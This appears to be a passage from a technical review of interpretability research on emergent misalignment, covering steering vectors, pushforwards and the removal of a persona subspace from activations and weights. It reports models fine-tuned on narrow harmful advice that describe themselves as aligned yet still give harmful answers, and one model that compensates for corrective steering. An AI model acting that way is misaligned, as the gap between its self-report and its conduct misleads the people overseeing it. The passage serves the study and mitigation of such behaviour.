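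The models' behaviour fits this separation. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned description every time. But when given ten attempts at each question, the models trained on legal or security advice gave at least one harmful answer to more than 90% of the questions, much like the first group.

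A harm probe would score the two groups of models similarly, although only one group presents itself as aligned. Their weight differences should contain both the harm and the self-presentation, so a name based on a shared harm direction would leave out the self-presentation. The activation analysis is preliminary and would be stronger with a benign fine-tune on each topic.

Results across model families are less encouraging. Syed used linear regression to map activations from one model to another, then steered the second model with the first model's direction. This reduced code spillover in six of the twelve pairings, by 13 to 46 answers out of 115. In all six, at least one control direction, such as a random one, had a comparable effect, so the reduction probably came from disturbing the receiving model rather than from a concept the two models share.

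### Steering without recreating the natural activation

Even a specific steering vector may not match anything the model does without steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) distinguishes between changing a value that the model later uses and merely pushing the model towards an answer.

They first built a case in which steering does change such a value. They trained language models on a puzzle where each move changes a state, and had the models write the state after every move. One part of the state, a hidden bit, depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activation at the token for the current state so that it encoded the opposite bit, but left the written token unchanged. If the model uses that value, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

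It did so 80% of the time under one version of the puzzle's rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in a random subspace. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which would not happen if the edit simply favoured one answer.

They then tested function vectors, a common kind of steering vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads. Qwen's task was to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama's was to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained examples with shuffled answers, which hid the task, and the researchers tested whether the function vector could restore it. For comparison, they copied in the activations the model produces when the examples are correct. The table gives the gain in the log-probability margin of the right answer, as a share of the gain from copying those activations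 at every layer from the steering point onwards.

| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Best of four other directions, same length as the usual function vector | 0.665 | 0.085 |

At their usual strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in activation in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They worked without recreating the activation that the model would normally have at that layer. The vector was specific to the task in Llama but not in Qwen, where other structured directions of the same length worked at least as well.

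These are two selected settings, and the natural activation was copied only at the final token of the prompt. The model may store the task across several layers or tokens. Copying one activation would then fail even if it were part of the natural process.

The result still matters for weight differences because a pushforward has a natural size. If fine-tuning shifts an activation by 1 unit and steering needs 50 units in the same direction to produce the behaviour, fine-tuning is unlikely to work through that shift alone. Cosine similarity doesn't measure this difference in size, so anyone who compares a weight difference with a steering vector should also report the ratio of the pushforward's length to the steering vector's.

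### Removing a persona from activations and from weights

Nadaf's experiments compare the two spaces most directly, because they use the same persona subspace in both. The subspace has up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. If the orthonormal columns of Q span the subspace at one layer, removing it replaces each activation h with h − QQᵀh.

During fine-tuning on harmful advice, this filter stops the persona component from reaching later layers at those points and stops the training signal from reaching earlier layers through that component. Nadaf switched the filter off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned, without the filter's direct effect on the output.

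| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations throughout training | 0.0% | 27.7% with no filter, 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Removed from activations after training | 17.7% | 27.9% with no filter, 28.2% with a random subspace |
| Removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% with no filter |
| Weight gradient restricted to the subspace | 11.5% | 26.7% with no filter |
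| Main persona direction added to the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% with a random vector |

The first result changed little in several variations. The rate stayed at zero when the training data was about extreme sports, and was 0.02% after a second pass through the data. It was also zero when Nadaf first removed the part of the subspace that overlapped with the model's ordinary assistant persona.

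When the main direction was added at 15% of an activation's typical length, 0.3% of answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 5.6% at 20%, 19.8% at 25% and 45.4% at 30%. At 50%, fewer than one answer in twenty was coherent.

Removal from finished models was less complete, eliminating only about a third of the misalignment. The experiment can't show whether this is because the trained models had other ways to produce misaligned answers or because the filter works less well when applied late.

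### What the removal also destroyed

Filtering the activations during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour of giving bad financial advice, which fell from 90% of the financial test questions to none. Nadaf had decided in advance that this drop should not exceed five percentage points, so the method failed by that standard.

The loss is hard to interpret because the same judge's alignment score determines both results. Anything that makes all answers look aligned would make both broad misalignment and bad financial advice seem to disappear. A harmless fine-tune kept its behaviour under the filter, but it would have passed that test even if the filter made every answer look aligned. Perhaps giving reckless advice is one instance of the reckless persona, and neither can be removed without the other. The filter may also have removed the model's ability to play any character, which Nadaf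 did not test.

The random subspace is a weaker control than it looks. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average 0.08% of an activation's squared length, while the persona subspace contains much more, so removing the persona subspace takes away more of what the model uses. A fairer control would be a subspace that contains as much of the activations' squared length as the persona subspace but is unrelated to personas.

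The type of intervention also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment from *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. The model apparently learned to compensate for the steering. Deleting a component adds no steering, so the model has nothing to compensate for.

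### Why the weight filter missed

Filtering the weight gradient did not change misalignment, and the model still learned its narrow task. The way Nadaf translated the subspace could be a simpler explanation for this result than the persona existing in activation space but not in weight space.

The matrices that write to the residual stream have outputs in the same coordinates as the activations, so Nadaf applied the activation subspace to them unchanged. If the columns of U span the subspaces from all three layers together, the filter replaced the gradient of each LoRA output matrix B with

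(I − UUᵀ)∇B

This prevents training from making a matrix write directly along the persona directions, but the matrix can still write something that a later layer converts into the persona.

For example, suppose the persona direction is the first coordinate of the residual stream. Fine-tuning changes layer 10 so that it writes to the second coordinate. Layer 15, which fine-tuning does not change, copies the second coordinate into the first. By layer 18, the activation has moved along the persona direction. The weight filter removes nothing, because no weight change has a component along that direction. The activation filter at layer 18 removes the shift regardless of how it arose.

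Nadaf calls this translation "naive" for that reason. The accurate version uses the derivatives that the pushforward uses, in reverse. For an activation direction u, the weight change that increases u · h fastest is

(D_θh)ᵀu

which is called the pullback of u. In the example, it includes the connection from layer 10 through layer 15. It takes one backward pass per prompt to calculate, and Nadaf did not build it.

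Nadaf also tried the opposite filter, keeping only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, and 11.5% of answers were still misaligned. Training can therefore produce some misalignment by writing along the persona directions, but it doesn't need to. Nadaf did no matching run restricted to a random subspace, so the 11.5% may not be specific to the persona.

The edits to finished models have the same limitation. Nadaf found that 0.3% of the weight change in the three published models lay along the persona directions. If this is a share of squared length, it is close to the 0.23% that a random 12-dimensional subspace would contain. Subtracting that part did not selectively reduce misalignment in any of the three models. With the naive translation, though, a small share is not evidence of a small effect on the persona, since in the example the share is zero but the weight change produces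 the whole shift.

The edit deleted the persona directions from the outputs of six matrices in the original model, after which 97% of the misalignment direction seemed to re-form. Adding the persona direction to the edited model's activations produced misaligned preferences at the same strength as before. This was possible because the other layers could still write along the persona directions, and the edit had not changed how later layers respond to them. There was no further training, so nothing had regrown.

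Another experiment suggests that some weight directions do matter. Nadaf combined the main output directions of the three misaligned models' updates into an eight-dimensional subspace and prevented a new fine-tune from writing to it. The log-probability margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace of the same size. The margin for portraying a bad character on request also fell, from 9.3 to 3.5, while the random constraint left it almost unchanged. This subspace came from weight differences rather than activations, and nobody has measured how it relates to the persona subspace.

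The pushforward offers a way to make that connection without choosing a translation, because for any weight difference τ,

u · (D_θh τ) = ((D_θh)ᵀu) · τ

The left side is the first-order shift in the activations along the persona direction, and two forward passes per prompt are enough to estimate it. A team could estimate it for a harmful run and its matched control. If the harmful run's shift were much larger than the control's across many kinds of prompt, its weight difference would affect the persona, regardless of its overlap with the naive directions.

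Turning that measurement into an edit would be harder. The pullback changes from prompt to prompt, so the pullbacks for a wide range of prompts may span a large part of weight space. Removing all of them could damage much else in the model, while removing only their average could leave the persona intact on many prompts.
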